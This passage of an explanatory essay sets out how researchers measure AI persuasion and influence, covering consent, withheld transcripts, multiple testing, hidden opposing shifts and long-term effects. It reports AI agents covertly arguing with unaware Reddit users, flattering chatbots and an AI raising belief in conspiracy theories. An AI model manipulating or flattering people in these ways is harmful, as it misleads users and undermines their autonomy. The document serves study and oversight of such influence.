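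Telling people that a study is about persuasion may put them on their guard, but hiding it raises a problem of consent. Researchers from the University of Zurich had AI agents argue with members of a Reddit forum who didn't know they were in an experiment. The forum's moderators objected publicly, and the experiment ended early. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines the tactics the agents used. DeepMind instead recruited paid volunteers, used invented charities and supplements, and explained everything afterwards in a video followed by a compulsory quiz. This approach is less realistic, because researchers can't ethically cause the serious harm that an overseer most wants to prevent.

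Outsiders can rerun Hackenburg and colleagues' statistics but can't audit most of the conversations behind them. The researchers published 24 example conversations and withheld the rest, partly to protect personal data and partly because transcripts labeled with their persuasive effects could be used to train more persuasive models.

An experiment finds influence only on the outcomes it measures. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) looked at how people felt about talking to other people, which a survey about the AI would probably leave out. But measuring more outcomes raises the risk of a false alarm, because when there is no real effect, about one in twenty tests at the usual threshold will still find one. To test 20 outcomes with the same overall risk as testing one, a researcher using the simplest correction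 needs about 1.9 times as many participants.

Averages can also hide influence that pushes people in opposite directions. If a flattering chatbot moves supporters of the congestion charge from 70 to 75 and an equal number of opponents from 30 to 25, the average stays at 50. Measuring people's views before the conversation solves this if researchers plan to analyse the two sides separately. DeepMind's researchers did something similar by counting strengthened beliefs and reversed beliefs as different outcomes.

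Most experiments last minutes, so they would miss any effects that take weeks to build up. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed 3,532 people over time and adjusted the models' internal workings to vary how much the models encouraged a relationship with the user. Gausen says that in long-running studies, people came to seek more AI companionship while enjoying it less.

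Finally, the size of a shift doesn't show whether it was for the better. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, an AI raised belief in conspiracy theories about as much as it lowered it. Arguing against a theory had a large effect on the mock social media posts that participants wrote afterward, while arguing for one had little. The researchers could call one direction harmful because nearly all the theories were false. But fact-checking can't settle how much support a congestion charge should have, so an overseer who finds that a chatbot raised support by 6 points still has to read the conversations to judge whether it persuaded people fairly.
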